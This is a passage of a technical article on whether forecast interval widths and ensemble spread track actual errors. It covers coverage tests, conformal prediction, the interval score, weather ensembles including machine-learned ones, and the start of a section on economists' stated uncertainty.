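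Comparing averages over all forecasts without sorting them is not enough. The average predicted and actual squared errors are both 5 whether the forecaster uses the right widths, shuffles them, or publishes a standard deviation of 2.24 every day. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, report that weather centres often rely on this comparison alone. They prove that the averages can match even when the forecasts vary more from day to day than the weather does. A centre that adjusts its ensemble to close a gap between the averages can therefore make its forecasts worse.

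Small ensembles cause trouble even in the sorted comparison. A forecaster with 11 model runs has only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the group with the largest spreads contains many days whose spread is large by chance. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, measured the effect on 200,000 simulated forecasts that were perfect by construction. The expected slope is

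$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2)+\text{noise}}$$

where the noise is the variance that comes from estimating $\sigma^2$ with few runs. For normal distributions and $m$ runs it is the average of $2\sigma^4/(m-1)$. With standard deviations of 1 and 3, a perfect forecaster gets a slope of 0.66 with 11 runs and 0.91 with 51. With 1.8 and 2.2, the slopes are 0.16 and 0.49.

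Spaeth and Roberts show how to estimate the expected slope from the ensemble alone, so that a forecaster can compare the measured slope with that estimate instead of with 1. This is the right comparison for judging the weather model. But a user who takes the spread of 11 runs at face value still gets intervals that are too wide on high-spread days and too narrow on low-spread days, even if the model is not at fault.

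Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem (2015), in *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*, avoid relying on groups by using logarithms. An error is the standard deviation times a standard normal draw $z$, so

$$\log|e| = \log\sigma + \log|z|$$

The scatter of $|e|$ grows with $\sigma$, but the scatter of $\log|e|$ doesn't, so we can fit an ordinary straight line to $\log|e|$ against $\log\sigma$. Its slope should be 1, and its intercept should be about −0.64, the average of $\log|z|$ (in natural logarithms). If all the intervals are half as wide as they should be, the slope is still 1 but the intercept rises by 0.69. The exaggerated widths give a slope of 0.18. However, the logarithm gives great weight to tiny errors. Errors of 0.01 and 0.1 degrees are as far apart on a log scale as errors of 1 and 10. The logarithm is also undefined for an error of zero, which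 happens often when forecasters round temperatures.

### Testing coverage case by case

Users of intervals may care less about the average error than about how often the outcome falls outside the interval. Statisticians often check this with Christoffersen's test, which treats the record as a sequence of hits and misses and checks whether there are too many misses and whether they cluster. *Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) states that a valid 90% interval should miss 10% of the time, and that past misses should not help predict the next one.

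The test statistic has two parts. For $n$ forecasts with $x$ misses and a target miss rate of $\alpha$, the part for coverage is

$$LR_{\text{cov}} = 2\log\frac{(x/n)^x(1-x/n)^{n-x}}{\alpha^x(1-\alpha)^{n-x}}$$

It compares how well the observed miss rate and the target rate explain the record. The part for clustering is

$$LR_{\text{ind}} = 2\log\frac{(1-\pi_{01})^{T_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{T_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{T_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{T_{11}}}{(1-\pi)^{T_{00}+T_{10}}\,\pi^{T_{01}+T_{11}}}$$

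Here 0 stands for a hit and 1 for a miss, and $T_{ij}$ counts the times $j$ came right after $i$, so $T_{01}$ counts the misses that came right after a hit. The miss rate is $\pi_{01}$ after a hit, $\pi_{11}$ after a miss, and $\pi$ overall. If the intervals are valid and the record is long, each part of the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, and the sum exceeds 5.99 equally rarely.

Suppose calm and difficult days come in spells, so that tomorrow is the same kind of day as today 90% of the time. In 250 days the fixed ±3.85 interval misses about 25 times, almost always on difficult days. About 4.5 of those misses come right after another miss, compared with 2.5 if misses were independent. The clustering statistic is then about 1.7, too low for the test to reject the interval. With 1,000 days it is about 6.6, which is high enough. If calm and difficult days instead follow one another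 at random, the misses don't cluster, and the test won't reject the fixed interval however many days are included.

A forecaster who can tell difficult days from easy ones needs far less data to detect an invalid interval. In the same 250 days, all 25 misses fall on the roughly 125 difficult days, where a valid 90% interval would miss 12.5 times on average. A valid interval would miss 25 or more times in fewer than one in a thousand such records.

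Christoffersen's test checks for dependence only between consecutive days. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, replaced it with a regression-based test for intraday market returns, whose volatility follows a regular daily pattern. Dumitrescu and colleagues divide the record into blocks and test whether the number of misses per block follows the binomial distribution, as it would if misses were independent. This can detect clustering over several days.

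All these tests need many misses, which are rare when the stated probability is high. Lopez, in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, studied US rules that took effect in 1998, under which banks forecast a loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. The rules accepted four or fewer exceedances in 250 days, so a bank with a true exceedance rate of 2% would still pass 44% of the time. Lopez also simulated returns with changing volatility and found that a constant interval and a variable one could each have the expected 25 exceedances in 500 days, although only the variable one was right at each point in time.

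Outside finance, researchers more often compare coverage between groups of cases. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, review several ways of doing this:

- The coverage gap is the average distance between each group's coverage and the target. For the fixed interval in the example it is 10 percentage points, because coverage is nearly 100% on calm days and 80% on difficult ones. But even perfect intervals have an average gap of about 5 points if each group has only 20 cases.
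- Size-stratified coverage groups the cases by the interval's width. This exposes the coin-toss widths, whose narrow intervals cover 66% and wide ones 95%. But fixed-width intervals all fall into one group, with 90% coverage, so they pass.
- Worst-slab coverage searches many slices of the data for the one with the lowest coverage. With little data it makes good intervals look bad, because some slice will have low coverage by chance.

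Braun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict which outcomes will fall inside their intervals. If coverage is 90% in every case, no classifier can beat a constant prediction of 90%. For the fixed interval in the example, a classifier that predicts 100% on calm days and 80% on difficult days has an average squared error of 0.08, against 0.09 for the constant. The difference is a lower bound on how uneven the coverage is, provided the forecaster tests the classifier on cases it wasn't trained on. If the classifier does no better than the constant, coverage may still be uneven, because the classifier may be poor or lack the relevant information.

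The choice of groups leaves room for cherry-picking. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) reduces this risk by grouping by phase of the season and fixing the groups before computing the results. It still had to drop the Nile river data, which had too few test points per group.

*Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (2026) points out that when errors are lopsided, an interval can have the right local coverage while both its ends are in the wrong place. For example, all its misses might be on one side. The road manager from the salting example cares only about the lower end, so they should check how often temperatures fall below it.

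### Why nobody can guarantee coverage in every case

No method can guarantee the right coverage in every case without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a doctor who gives each patient a 95% interval for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The intervals can be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

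Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that if a method guarantees the stated coverage for every possible patient under every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length wherever patients differ on a continuous scale, such as age or weight. This is because no earlier patient exactly matches the new one. Unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly, the data can't rule out a wildly different response at the new patient's exact age and weight.

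A weaker requirement is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases. A forecaster can meet it by publishing 99% intervals for every case, because at most 1% of all cases are then misses, and even if they all fell in one such group, they would be at most 10% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee does essentially better on expected interval length. In the example, the forecaster would have to widen the fixed interval from ±3.85 to about ±6.98.

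Methods used in practice guarantee coverage on average and approximate it for individual cases. Plain conformal prediction gives every interval the same half-width, based on the model's past errors. Suppose we have the sizes of 99 errors on cases the model wasn't trained on. For a 90% interval, the half-width is the 90th smallest. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is no larger than the half-width 90% of the time. This argument requires only that the new case could equally well have been any of the old ones, so it holds however bad the model is.

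A locally adaptive version divides each past error by its predicted size, $\hat\sigma$, and takes the 90th smallest ratio, $q$. The published interval is the point forecast $\pm\, q\hat\sigma$. Boruah's second model worked this way for steel. If $\hat\sigma$ is right in the weather example, $q$ comes out near 1.645 and coverage is 90% on both kinds of day. If a coin toss sets $\hat\sigma$ to 1 or 3, average coverage is still 90%, but $q$ rises to 2.62. The half-widths become 2.62 and 7.86, and the intervals are 36% wider on average than the fixed ones. The coverage guarantee therefore does not ensure that the intervals are wider when larger errors are likely.

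Other adaptive methods estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles directly and then correct them for coverage, or give more weight to past errors from similar cases. These methods can all fail on the same cases. *Conformalized Percentile Interval* (2026) compared five conformal methods and found that all had coverage below 90% in the same group of one dataset. In *PICPIs*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) group cases by the model's prediction instead of by their characteristics. They look for ranges, such as 10% to 20%, where the event happens 10% to 20% of the time among cases whose predicted probability is in the range. This is achievable with enough data, but it holds for the group on average and not necessarily for each case.

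### The interval score

Gneiting and colleagues advise maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which suggests discarding the forecasters whose intervals are miscalibrated and then choosing the one with the narrowest intervals. The result depends on how strict the calibration check is. If the check covers only average coverage, this procedure would select the narrower ±2.04 and ±4.22 intervals over the correct ones. Checking coverage on each kind of day avoids this. No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so one also needs a way to weigh slightly worse calibration against much narrower intervals.

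The interval score does this with one number. It goes back to Winkler in 1972, and *conformalForecast* (2026), a software package for evaluating forecasts, includes it as a standard measure. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with a miss rate of $\alpha$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$IS = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The score for a 90% interval adds 1 point for each degree of width and 20 points for each degree by which the outcome falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better. Raising the upper end by a degree therefore improves the expected score only if the outcome has more than a 1 in 20 chance of lying above it. The expected score is best when the upper end is the 95th percentile and, by the same reasoning, the lower end is the 5th percentile.

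In the example, the five sets of intervals below have the same point forecasts and differ only in their widths.

| Half-widths | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.64 on calm days, ±4.93 on difficult days | 90% | 6.58 | 8.25 |
| ±2.04 on calm days, ±4.22 on difficult days | 90% | 6.26 | 8.58 |
| ±3.85 every day | 90% | 7.70 | 10.53 |
| ±1.64 or ±4.93 by coin toss | 80% | 6.58 | 12.91 |
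| ±2.62 or ±7.86 by coin toss | 90% | 10.48 | 13.70 |

The right widths score best, and the widths with the lowest average come second. When the standard deviations are 1.8 and 2.2, the right widths score 8.25 and the best fixed width scores 8.36, so the gain over the fixed width shrinks from 22% to about 1%.

The score also rewards good point forecasts. A forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.9 every day would score 7.84 with fixed-width intervals, which is better than every score in the table. Average scores give most weight to whatever has the largest errors, so *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* divides each score by the typical size of past errors before averaging over series with different units.

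### Choosing a fair rival

To test whether varying the width helps, forecasters can compare variable-width intervals with fixed-width ones that have the same point forecasts, lead time and coverage. They should set both kinds of width from past errors only, because tuning the fixed width on the test period would give it an unfair advantage. Coverage has to match because fixed intervals that cover 95% of outcomes will look needlessly wide beside variable ones that cover 90%.

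Differences in coverage can reverse a comparison of interval widths. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) compares fixed-width conformal intervals with a "Mondrian" method, which sets the width for each group of cases from that group's past errors. On two of its datasets, the Mondrian intervals were wider on average, but after adjustment to the same coverage they were about 17% and 8% narrower.

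The other useful comparison is with the same widths shuffled at random among the cases, which keeps their average and variation but breaks their link with the errors. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the standard deviation of the widths divided by their mean as a simple measure of how well intervals adapt, but in the example this is 0.5 for both the right widths and the shuffled ones. The interval score separates them, at 8.25 for the right widths and 12.91 for the shuffled ones. Repeating the shuffle a thousand times shows how much of the difference could be luck. Hopson and colleagues similarly pair each ensemble with a randomly chosen outcome to represent a forecaster with no skill.

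Forecasters need to compare variable widths with both shuffled and fixed ones, because widths can be informative and still score worse than a constant width. If 60% of the "calm" and "difficult" labels are right, the variable intervals score 11.98, which is better than the shuffled widths but worse than the fixed ones. If the two labels have equal error rates, the variable intervals score better than the fixed ones only when more than about 76% of the labels are right.

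Shuffling widths over a whole year also removes their seasonal pattern. If errors are larger in winter than in summer, widths that follow the seasons will beat the shuffled widths even if they give no information about which January days will have larger errors. Shuffling within each month removes this advantage. Hopson and colleagues suggest comparing ensembles with a harder benchmark, a statistical model that predicts the size of the error from the size of the forecast, for example by predicting larger errors when the forecast is for heavy rain. They warn that such a model may perform better than the ensemble's spread and take less computation.

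### Better scores and lower costs

The interval score for a 90% interval equals the combined cost of two shops that order stock at opposite ends of the interval. The shop ordering at the upper end loses 19 on each missing unit and 1 on each spare one, and these losses are reversed for the shop ordering at the lower end. In the example, the right widths cut both shops' costs by 22%. The shop in the previous section, whose costs are 9 and 1, saves 17%, and a shop with equal costs saves nothing.

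The benefit looks smaller on scores that cover the whole distribution. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts by a perfect 50-member ensemble with a typical amount of variation in spread. They compared the ensemble with a fixed error distribution on the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect averages the costs of shops that order at every percentile from 0 to 100. The ensemble's own distribution improved the score by 6%, and grouping past errors by spread improved it by 3%. The perfect forecaster in the running example also gains about 6% on this score. The improvement is concentrated in the tails, so a user who cares about the middle of the distribution gains much less than the 90% interval score suggests, and one who guards against rare extremes may gain more.

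Intervals with a better score can still lead to larger losses for the user. Anna's intervals from the previous section score better than Ben's (8.25 against 8.66, where lower is better), but a user with squared-error loss does better with Ben. This can also happen when the point forecasts are identical. If 73% of the labels are right, the variable intervals score worse than the fixed ones (10.77 against 10.53), but the 9-to-1 shop that believes the labels pays 4.15 a day, slightly less than the 4.21 it would pay with the best constant buffer.

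The average score also includes cases that make no difference to the user. Better interval widths on nights with a forecast of 15 degrees improve the score but don't help the road manager. When the evaluator knows what a mistake costs, it makes sense to score forecasts by that cost. Lopez proposes this for bank regulators, with a penalty for each loss beyond the forecast that grows with the square of the excess. In simulations, this separated good risk models from bad ones better than counting those losses did, because it also used the size of each loss.

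## Weather forecasts: does the spread follow the error?

Weather forecasters find out within days how wrong they were, so they can check their stated uncertainty against thousands of outcomes. Before they had ensembles, they had to judge that uncertainty themselves.

### Four forecasters in Denver

In the Denver experiment, Murphy and Winkler had the two forecasters with variable-width intervals make five judgements at even odds. Each first named the temperature that the day's high was equally likely to be above or below. They then split the range below it into two equally likely parts, split the lower part again, and did the same above. These five temperatures give a 50% interval and a 75% interval. The other two forecasters named a middle temperature in the same way and centred their 5- and 9-degree ranges on it.

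| Format | Stated probability | Temperature fell inside | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable width | 50% | 45.5% | 6.2°F |
| Variable width | 75% | 73.5% | 11.7°F |
| Fixed width | 60% on average | 46% | 5°F |
| Fixed width | 80% on average | 66% | 9°F |

The four forecasters' point forecasts were similarly accurate, with a mean squared error of about 24, or a typical error of 4.9 degrees. If the errors are normally distributed, a 50% interval should be 6.6 degrees wide and a 75% interval 11.3 degrees, close to the widths the first pair chose. The second pair's probabilities would be right if the typical error were only 3.0 to 3.5 degrees.

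The variable-width intervals were also far narrower than ranges taken from the same month in the previous five years, which averaged 14.8 and 24.2 degrees wide. Most of that advantage comes from more accurate centres, since the forecasters' point forecasts missed by 3.8 degrees on average and the historical medians by 8.9.

It is harder to tell whether the widths followed the errors. The hit rate didn't rise or fall systematically with the width, which is a good sign, because widths chosen at random would miss more often when they were narrow. But only a few widths, such as 5 and 7 degrees for the 50% intervals, came up often enough to compare. One forecaster's 50% intervals contained the temperature 37.5% of the time and the other's 52.9%. Murphy and Winkler had no constant-width intervals around the same point forecasts to compare with, so the experiment can't show how useful it was to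 vary the width.

### Forecasting forecast skill

Roulston (2005) reports in *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts* that Anders Ångström was already using past errors to produce frost probabilities in the 1920s. In the 1960s Edward Lorenz showed that the atmosphere is chaotic and that its predictability changes from day to day. This raised the hope that forecasters could say how far to trust each day's forecast. Tennekes and colleagues summarized the idea in 1987 at a workshop of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF): "No forecast is complete without a forecast of forecast skill!"

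Weather forecasters used ensembles to make forecast intervals widen when a forecast is likely to be wrong. ECMWF's ensemble starts 50 runs from slightly different versions of the current weather. ECMWF picks some of these differences because they will grow fastest, and it also makes random changes to the model's physics during the run. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) explains that small errors grow fastest along the storm tracks of the middle latitudes, where strong contrasts between warm and cold air feed storms and make the atmosphere "baroclinically unstable". The runs stay close together in settled weather, but when a storm is forming, a small difference in where it starts becomes a large difference in where it ends up, and the spread grows.

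*Flow-dependent reliability*, an ECMWF presentation by Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2017), compares forecast runs from two starting dates. On the first, the runs looked almost identical at the start but had nothing in common after about four days, although run 32 happened to match the real weather well. On the second, many more of the runs matched it well. The 1980s researchers hoped that the spread would distinguish such days in advance.

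### Days with unusual spread

Whitaker and Loughe looked for a link between spread and error in ensembles from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. They expected the two to correlate better in places where spread varies a lot from day to day, and the geographical pattern in the data was consistent with this. Extreme spread should be the most useful, because a user who sees ordinary spread can only expect the ordinary error.

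Few days have an extreme spread. If the logarithm of the spread is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, the middle of the typical range, the spread is between 0.76 and 1.31 times its median on half of all days. It is at least 1.9 times the median on the widest 5% of days and about half the median or less on the narrowest 5%. A forecaster needs a long record at each location to know which values are extreme there, a practical problem that Whitaker and Loughe discuss.

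The simulated forecasts by Grimit and Mass show the same pattern. Knowing the spread improved the predicted error distribution most when the spread was very large or very small, and hardly at all when it was about average.

They also found that the best measure of spread depends on the user. Suppose someone only wants to know whether the outcome will fall in the same category as the forecast, out of ten equally likely categories. Sorting past forecasts by the share of runs in the fullest category improved predictions of the chance of success by 10%, compared with always quoting the average success rate. Sorting by variance improved them by only 2.5%. For a user who cares about the size of the error, variance was the better measure, with a gain of 3.1% compared with 1.2% for the share of runs in the fullest category. The full ensemble did better than either measure in both cases.

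These gains are for a perfect ensemble. Grimit and Mass report that studies of real ensembles have rarely found correlations between spread and error above 0.6 or 0.7, and have often found much weaker ones. They tested eight-member ensembles over the Pacific Northwest, with 129 cases from the winter of 2002–03. They checked the forecasts mainly against a gridded analysis, a best estimate of the actual weather on a regular grid. Their first checks against weather stations suggested a weaker link.

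### One year at Heathrow

In *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* (around 2003), Jewson tested whether the link between spread and error improves an actual forecast. He used ECMWF's 51-member forecasts of daily average temperature at London's Heathrow airport for every day of 2002, up to ten days ahead. He removed the seasonal cycle in both the average temperature and its variability, so that the spread would not seem useful just because winter is harder to forecast than summer.

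Each candidate forecast was a normal distribution centred on a corrected ensemble mean, and only the standard deviation differed. Here $s$ is the day's spread, and Jewson fitted $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to past errors. The score was the likelihood, or how probable the forecasts made the temperatures that occurred.

| Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|
| $\gamma$ (constant) | Better than the historical distribution at every lead time |
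| $s$ | Worse than the constant at every lead time, and worse than the historical distribution 1 and 2 days ahead |
| $\delta s$ | Worse than the constant at almost every lead time |
| $\gamma+\delta s$ | Slightly better than the constant on the data used for fitting, no better on new data |

To test on new data, Jewson fitted the formulas on one half of the year and scored them on the other, in both directions.

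The spread contained information, since $\delta$ was significantly above zero at every lead time. But beyond the first day, the best fit shrank the spread's variations to about 60% of their size and added a constant. The raw spread varied by 20% to 50% of its average. After the correction, it varied by barely more than the roughly 10% expected from estimating a standard deviation with 51 runs.

In the earlier example, the standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.2 represent a variation of 10%, and using the right widths improved the interval score by only about 1%. A gain that small could easily go unnoticed in six months of forecasts. Jewson advised users of temperature forecasts to ignore the spread until better evidence appeared, and to build their probabilities from the ensemble mean and its past errors.

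The evidence comes from one station over one year, and ECMWF may have changed its model during that year. The ensemble's spread was also far below the real uncertainty one and two days ahead. Jewson noted that spread might be more useful for rainfall.

### A year across North America

Roulston's study covers a much larger area, using ECMWF ensemble forecasts issued on 356 days from January 2004 on a one-degree grid over North America. Roulston compared the spread with two predictors of error that need no ensemble. One was the average error at the same place over the past 30 days. The other was the local gradient, which is how sharply the forecast changes from place to place. Where the gradient is steep, a slightly misplaced weather front causes a large error.

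The table shows how much of the day-to-day variation in the size of the temperature error each predictor explained at a given place.

| Days ahead | Spread | Past 30 days' errors | Both cheap predictors | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.8% | 6.2% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| 7 | 11.9% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 13.6% |

The spread was the best single predictor, explaining 11% to 12% of the variance. It added about seven percentage points to what the predictors that take little computation explained together. Its correlation of about 0.33 to 0.35 is a little below the 0.36 that a perfect ensemble would reach when spread variability is at the low end of its typical range.

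If the standard deviation of the error were 1.45 on half the days and 2.55 on the other half, a perfect forecaster's spread would have a correlation of 0.33 with the absolute error. Using the right width each day would then improve the interval score by about 9% over a fixed width, far more than Jewson's results suggest. Part of this gap comes from the seasons, which Roulston left in the data.

Another part of the difference probably comes from what each study compared the forecasts with. Roulston used ECMWF's own analysis, while Jewson used a thermometer. A station's temperature depends on local conditions that the model doesn't represent, which adds an error of much the same typical size every day. Suppose the model's errors have standard deviations of 1 on calm days and 3 on difficult days, and local effects add an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The combined standard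 deviations are 2.2 and 3.6, so the variation around their average falls from 50% to 23%. Users who need a forecast for one place therefore gain less from a varying width than the gridded results imply.

An ensemble can help more with errors at several places at once. Roulston gives the example of a power company that serves two cities. If both cities are colder than forecast on the same day, demand is much higher than expected, but if the errors go in opposite directions, they partly cancel. Ten days ahead, the ensemble explained 15.2% of the variation in how temperature errors at pairs of places moved together, while data from the past 30 days explained 3.1%. Four days ahead, the figures were 4.8% and 4.1%.

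### How corrections can flatten the spread

Forecasters usually post-process an ensemble before users get it, correcting it statistically with the record of its past errors. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* examined this for temperature forecasts in the western United States and flow forecasts on the Brahmaputra River in South Asia. Post-processing could make the relationship between spread and error match that of a perfect ensemble, but it lost the information that a varying spread could have carried.

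Jewson's formula replaces a forecast's standard deviation $s$ with $\gamma+\delta s$. Suppose the right standard deviation is 1 on half the days and 3 on the rest, but a forecaster chooses between 1 and 3 by coin toss. Fitting the formula gives a $\delta$ of zero and a constant standard deviation of 2.24. The corrected spread matches the errors on average and no longer misleads anyone, but its width is fixed, because a correction can keep only the part of the variation that is related to the errors.

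Hopson and colleagues found that the correlation between spread and error in ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra basin was 0.33 one day ahead, when a perfect ensemble would have reached 0.68. Ten days ahead it was 0.36 against 0.49. The ensemble came closer to its limit at longer range, but that limit was lower because the spread varied less in proportion to its average. A simple statistical model that predicts larger errors when it forecasts heavier rain did better than the ensemble on this measure. When Hopson and colleagues sorted the forecasts by spread first, the statistical model was slightly better at short range and slightly worse at long range.

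Post-processing doesn't have to remove the variation in the spread. In *Ensemble Forecasts with Useful Skill-Spread Relationships*, Hopson (2014) warns that the spread of many ensembles varies too little to be useful, even if it is well calibrated. To forecast humidity in Africa's meningitis belt, where it affects the number of cases, and floods on the Brahmaputra and the Ganges, Hopson combined forecasts from several centres and corrected them with quantile regression. This method estimates each percentile of the outcome directly and can use the spread as an input. Hopson reports that the corrected forecasts were calibrated and that their spread still carried information about the error.

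### Right on average, wrong in some weather

ECMWF has improved its ensemble a great deal since Jewson's test. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2018) found in *Flow-Dependent Reliability* that its average spread now largely matches its average error. The 2017 presentation examines particular types of weather, where the two do not match.

Rodwell and colleagues started with 584 "busts", six-day forecasts for Europe that failed badly. On average, these forecasts began with a trough of low pressure over the Rocky Mountains and air ahead of it that favored large clusters of thunderstorms. Such storms disturb the jet stream, and the disturbance reaches Europe days later. The researchers then looked at 54 other occasions with the same pattern, because testing on the busts themselves would have guaranteed large errors.

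They checked very short forecasts, since after several days it is hard to tell where an error came from. For these they split the average squared gap between forecast and observation into parts:

$$\text{gap}^2 = \text{bias}^2 + \text{spread}^2 + \text{observation error}^2 + \text{residual}$$

The residual should be zero if the spread is right. On the 54 occasions, the ensemble's spread in high-altitude winds around the Great Lakes was larger than usual, so it did widen in the right situation. But the residual was significantly positive when the forecasts were compared with aircraft measurements, which means the spread had not widened enough and the forecasts were too confident.

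Satellite measurements of temperature from August to November 2011 showed a similar pattern. The spread was too small in regions with thunderstorms and too large under clear skies. Switching off the random changes to the model's physics improved the spread in clear regions and worsened it in stormy ones. Turning the randomness up or down everywhere can therefore improve the spread in one kind of region only by worsening it in the other. The evidence was weaker for warm conveyor belts, which are streams of moist air that rise ahead of cold fronts. The residual for surface winds in 50 such cases was positive but not statistically significant.

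Checks that pool all days will miss a spread that is too narrow in thunderstorms and too wide under clear skies if the two errors cancel out. Dirkson and Buehner propose replacing the usual comparison of averages with three statistics, which compare the mean and variance of the forecasts with those of the real weather, and the correlation among the ensemble's runs with their correlation with the real weather. This detects an ensemble whose forecasts vary too much from day to day, but it would still miss errors that cancel out.

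Spaeth and Roberts tested whether spread follows error from case to case in ECMWF's sub-seasonal forecasts, which look several weeks ahead. They removed the seasonal cycle and measured how steeply the squared error rises with the ensemble's variance at each location. The slope differed significantly from that of a perfect ensemble of the same size over only about 15% of the area, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Slopes were generally larger over land than over the ocean, because the variability of temperature near the ground changes more from case to case there. The physical ensemble's spread therefore roughly follows the error, though a test at one location can miss moderate faults when the record is short.

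### Machine-learned ensembles

Neural networks trained on decades of past weather now forecast better than the best physics-based models, and some produce ensembles. Cheon's Sonny-ENS does this by disabling a random part of the network at every 12-hour step, so each run differs. It is trained to minimize the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Grimit and Mass also used to score whole distributions. For 2022, its average CRPS was 8.3% lower than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble over lead times of 1 to 10 days. Google DeepMind's GenCast had already beaten the physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

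The usual check on their spread is the spread-skill ratio, which *FourCastNet 3* (2025) defines for an ensemble of $N$ runs as

$$\text{ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{N+1}{N}}\;\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error of the ensemble mean}}$$

The spread and the error are averages over the whole globe. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's FGN model, interprets a ratio of spread to error below 1 as overconfidence "on average" and a ratio above 1 as underconfidence. The table shows this ratio for two systems from 2026 alongside Sonny-ENS and ECMWF's physical ensemble. The figures for ASTRA come from *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026), and those for the other 2026 system and the physical ensemble come from *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), which introduced that system.

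| Ensemble | 1 day ahead | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 0.90 | 1.00 at 15 days |
| End-to-end system | 1.03 | 0.93 at 10 days |
| Sonny-ENS | about 0.99 | about 0.99 up to 10 days |
| ECMWF physical ensemble | 1.24 | just above 1 |

ECMWF's own machine-learned ensemble, AIFS, has a more mixed record. In *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), its spread matched its error less well than the physical ensemble's did for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather about 5.5 km up. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) compared wind speeds at that level in 207 forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026. AIFS had too much spread at first, but beyond about day 10 its ratio of spread to error was closer to 1 than that of the physical ensemble or a hybrid of the two.

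These figures are all averages over many days, so they don't show whether the spread is larger on days when the error is larger.

A lower CRPS doesn't show that the spread follows the error, because a more accurate ensemble mean also lowers the score. One day ahead, the error of Sonny-ENS's ensemble mean was 28% smaller than the physical ensemble's for temperature near the ground and 7% smaller for the height of the 500 hPa surface. Differences like these could account for the whole 8.3% improvement in the score. In Grimit and Mass's simulation, knowing the daily spread perfectly improved the CRPS by only 6% over using a constant error distribution.

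Some evidence suggests that machine-learned spread grows in the right places. In Sonny-ENS, the spread of the 500 hPa height grows 4.2-fold over three days near 50°N and only 1.5-fold at the equator. Cheon found that the map of this growth has a correlation of 0.91 with the storm growth rate predicted by theory. The training did not specify this pattern. But a forecaster could capture a fixed geographical pattern by giving each place its own constant interval width. When Cheon tried to predict how the spread on a given day departs from its usual pattern, adding the storm growth rate raised the share explained only from 1.2% to 1.6%.

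*Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) also found that the main patterns of uncertainty in both of ECMWF's ensembles resemble the pattern of errors, but it averaged the uncertainty and the errors over 51 forecasts from July and August 2025. Applying Jewson's comparison to a machine-learned ensemble would be more informative. This would mean keeping the ensemble's mean, replacing its spread with a constant for each place, season and lead time, and measuring how much the CRPS worsens.

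These networks may also fail to reproduce how real uncertainty grows. In the atmosphere, tiny differences between starting states should grow very quickly, and physics-based models reproduce this. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) found that none of the AI models it tested did, although they behaved like physics-based models when the starting differences were large. An AI ensemble therefore can't get a realistic spread just by varying the starting state, as traditional ensembles do, if the changes are very small.

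*Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) describes an AI model that forecasts weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. The forecasts were good at each gauge, but the model's predictions of how the gauges move together were worse than drawing weeks at random from the historical record. In experiments with a simplified atmosphere, more training data didn't remove the problem, and physics-based models didn't have it. An insurer of property along the whole coast could get a reasonable interval for each town from such a model but the wrong one for the total loss.

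## Economic, business and AI forecasts: does the width follow the error?

Weather forecasters see a new outcome every day and know a good deal about what makes some days hard to forecast. Economists get one figure a year for annual growth, and a business may have only a few years of monthly orders from each customer, so both have much less evidence about which of their forecasts are likely to be wrong.

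### Economists' stated uncertainty

Every quarter, economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters give point forecasts of output growth and inflation for the current year and the next. They also assign probabilities to several ranges of values. The standard deviation of the resulting distribution is the economist's stated uncertainty, and researchers can compare it with the later errors, as meteorologists compare spread with error.

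*Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty* (Clements, 2012) compares the economists' average stated standard deviation with the average standard deviation of their own errors, using the surveys from 1982 to 2010. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Quarters ahead | Growth, stated | Growth, actual | Inflation, stated | Inflation, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.66 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
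| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

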